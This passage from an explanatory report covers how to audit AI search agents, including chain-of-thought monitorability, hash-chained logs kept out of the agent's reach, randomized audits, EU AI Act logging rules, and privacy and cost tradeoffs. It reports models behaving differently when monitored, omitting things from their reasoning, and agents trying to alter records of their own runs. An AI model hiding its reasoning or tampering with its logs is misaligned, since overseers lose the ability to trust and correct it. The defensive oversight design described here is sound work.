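- Models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

These were not tests of search agents. The test of written reasoning also used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Models also had trouble continuing to leave things out when the reasoning was very long. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

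OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examines the first two properties during training. Models that were better at predicting text before further training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls the two properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

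For search, this mostly weakens the checks that depend on written reasoning, such as whether a guess appeared in the reasoning before it appeared in any result. A log of queries and results is less affected, because the search tool can record them whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. But if monitors given only actions are also missing more, auditors will have to rely more on rerunning searches with altered pages, which they can do only if someone saved the pages.

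### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own log can unintentionally make errors in it, for instance by leaving out a failed search when it tidies its notes. More worryingly, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI said its agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs, although METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering their reasoning.

The search tool should therefore write the record, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete it. Pezzuti and colleagues collected their results this way, instead of asking the model what it had received. The record should still include the agent's notes, but as evidence of what the agent wrote, which may differ from what it did.

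The operator can also make later changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. If $r_t$ is the $t$-th entry and $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code, the fingerprint is

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, r_t)$$

where $\|$ means that the two texts are joined together. With a suitable function, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. If someone changes the agent's second query, $h_2$ changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An auditor who has kept a copy of the last fingerprint somewhere else will see that it no longer matches. This detects changes to entries, but it doesn't show that an entry was accurate in the first place.

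How many audits are needed also depends on how durable the evidence is. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to show that rare, random audits can deter every type of agent if penalties can be large enough, evidence survives attempts to conceal it, and agents can't learn in advance what will be audited.

### What laws and standards require

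The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. These requirements were set to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

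Whether the Act covers a search agent depends on what people use the agent for. Looking up a film director's birthplace isn't high-risk, but helping a judge research facts and law is, and so are many uses in hiring and credit scoring. Even for high-risk uses, the Act mostly describes what a log is for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release. It doesn't list queries, results or pages, so a court's research agent might comply with a log that records each search but none of the text it returned.

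The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These requirements are close to the first few items in the minimum record, and lawmakers could extend them to other kinds of search.

Other rules leave similar gaps. US health privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that contain patients' data, which would cover an agent that opens a patient's file but not necessarily one that looks up a drug on the public web. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, calls for event logs at least while a system is in use, but it lets the organization decide most of what they contain. An operator could satisfy all of these rules and still be unable to show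 where an answer came from.

### Completeness against privacy and cost

Storage is the smallest of the costs. In *LongSearchEval*, no model averaged more than about 36 rounds or 18 opened pages per search. If each round returns ten 1-kilobyte results and each page's text takes 50 kilobytes, one search takes about 1.3 megabytes and 10,000 searches take about 13 gigabytes. Storing them at 2 cents per gigabyte costs around 26 cents a month. Running them at Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000 searches costs $3,600 if each round is billed as one search, not including the cost of running the model. Images and PDFs would take more space, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

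Reading the records is far more expensive. METR's investigation of the July incident covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze this material, or about $300 per transcript. Few operators would spend that much to check an ordinary search. Links from claims to passages can reduce the cost by letting an auditor check a single claim without reading the whole transcript.

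Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping everything. A person's questions can reveal an illness or a plan to leave a job, and an agent may add details from private files or earlier conversations to its queries. Removing names isn't always enough. AOL replaced names with numbers in the search logs it released in 2006, but New York Times reporters still identified one woman from her searches. Pezzuti and colleagues note that legal and ethical concerns have limited researchers' use of such logs ever since. The EU's data protection law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

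Some customers require *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the AI company doesn't store their requests or the model's responses. These customers can't use every search feature. OpenAI advises them not to run long research tasks in the background, and Anthropic's arrangement doesn't cover filtering search results with code. They also can't get a record from the company later, so they have to keep their own if they want to audit a search.

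A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record of every search for a short time, choose some at random to audit, and delete most of the rest. The choice has to come after the search, from records already saved, because nobody can go back and save a page once it has changed. How long to keep the records depends on how long it takes people to notice mistakes. A few weeks may be enough for film trivia, but someone might challenge a court's research years later.

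Operators can also handle queries and published pages differently. The pages usually reveal less about the user than the queries do, and they are the hardest part of the record to recover later. An operator who wants to protect users should therefore start by separating the record from the user's account and removing personal details from the queries, but keep the pages for as long as anyone might need to rerun the search. The edited queries will be less useful for tracing terms, because an auditor can't check a name the operator has removed.
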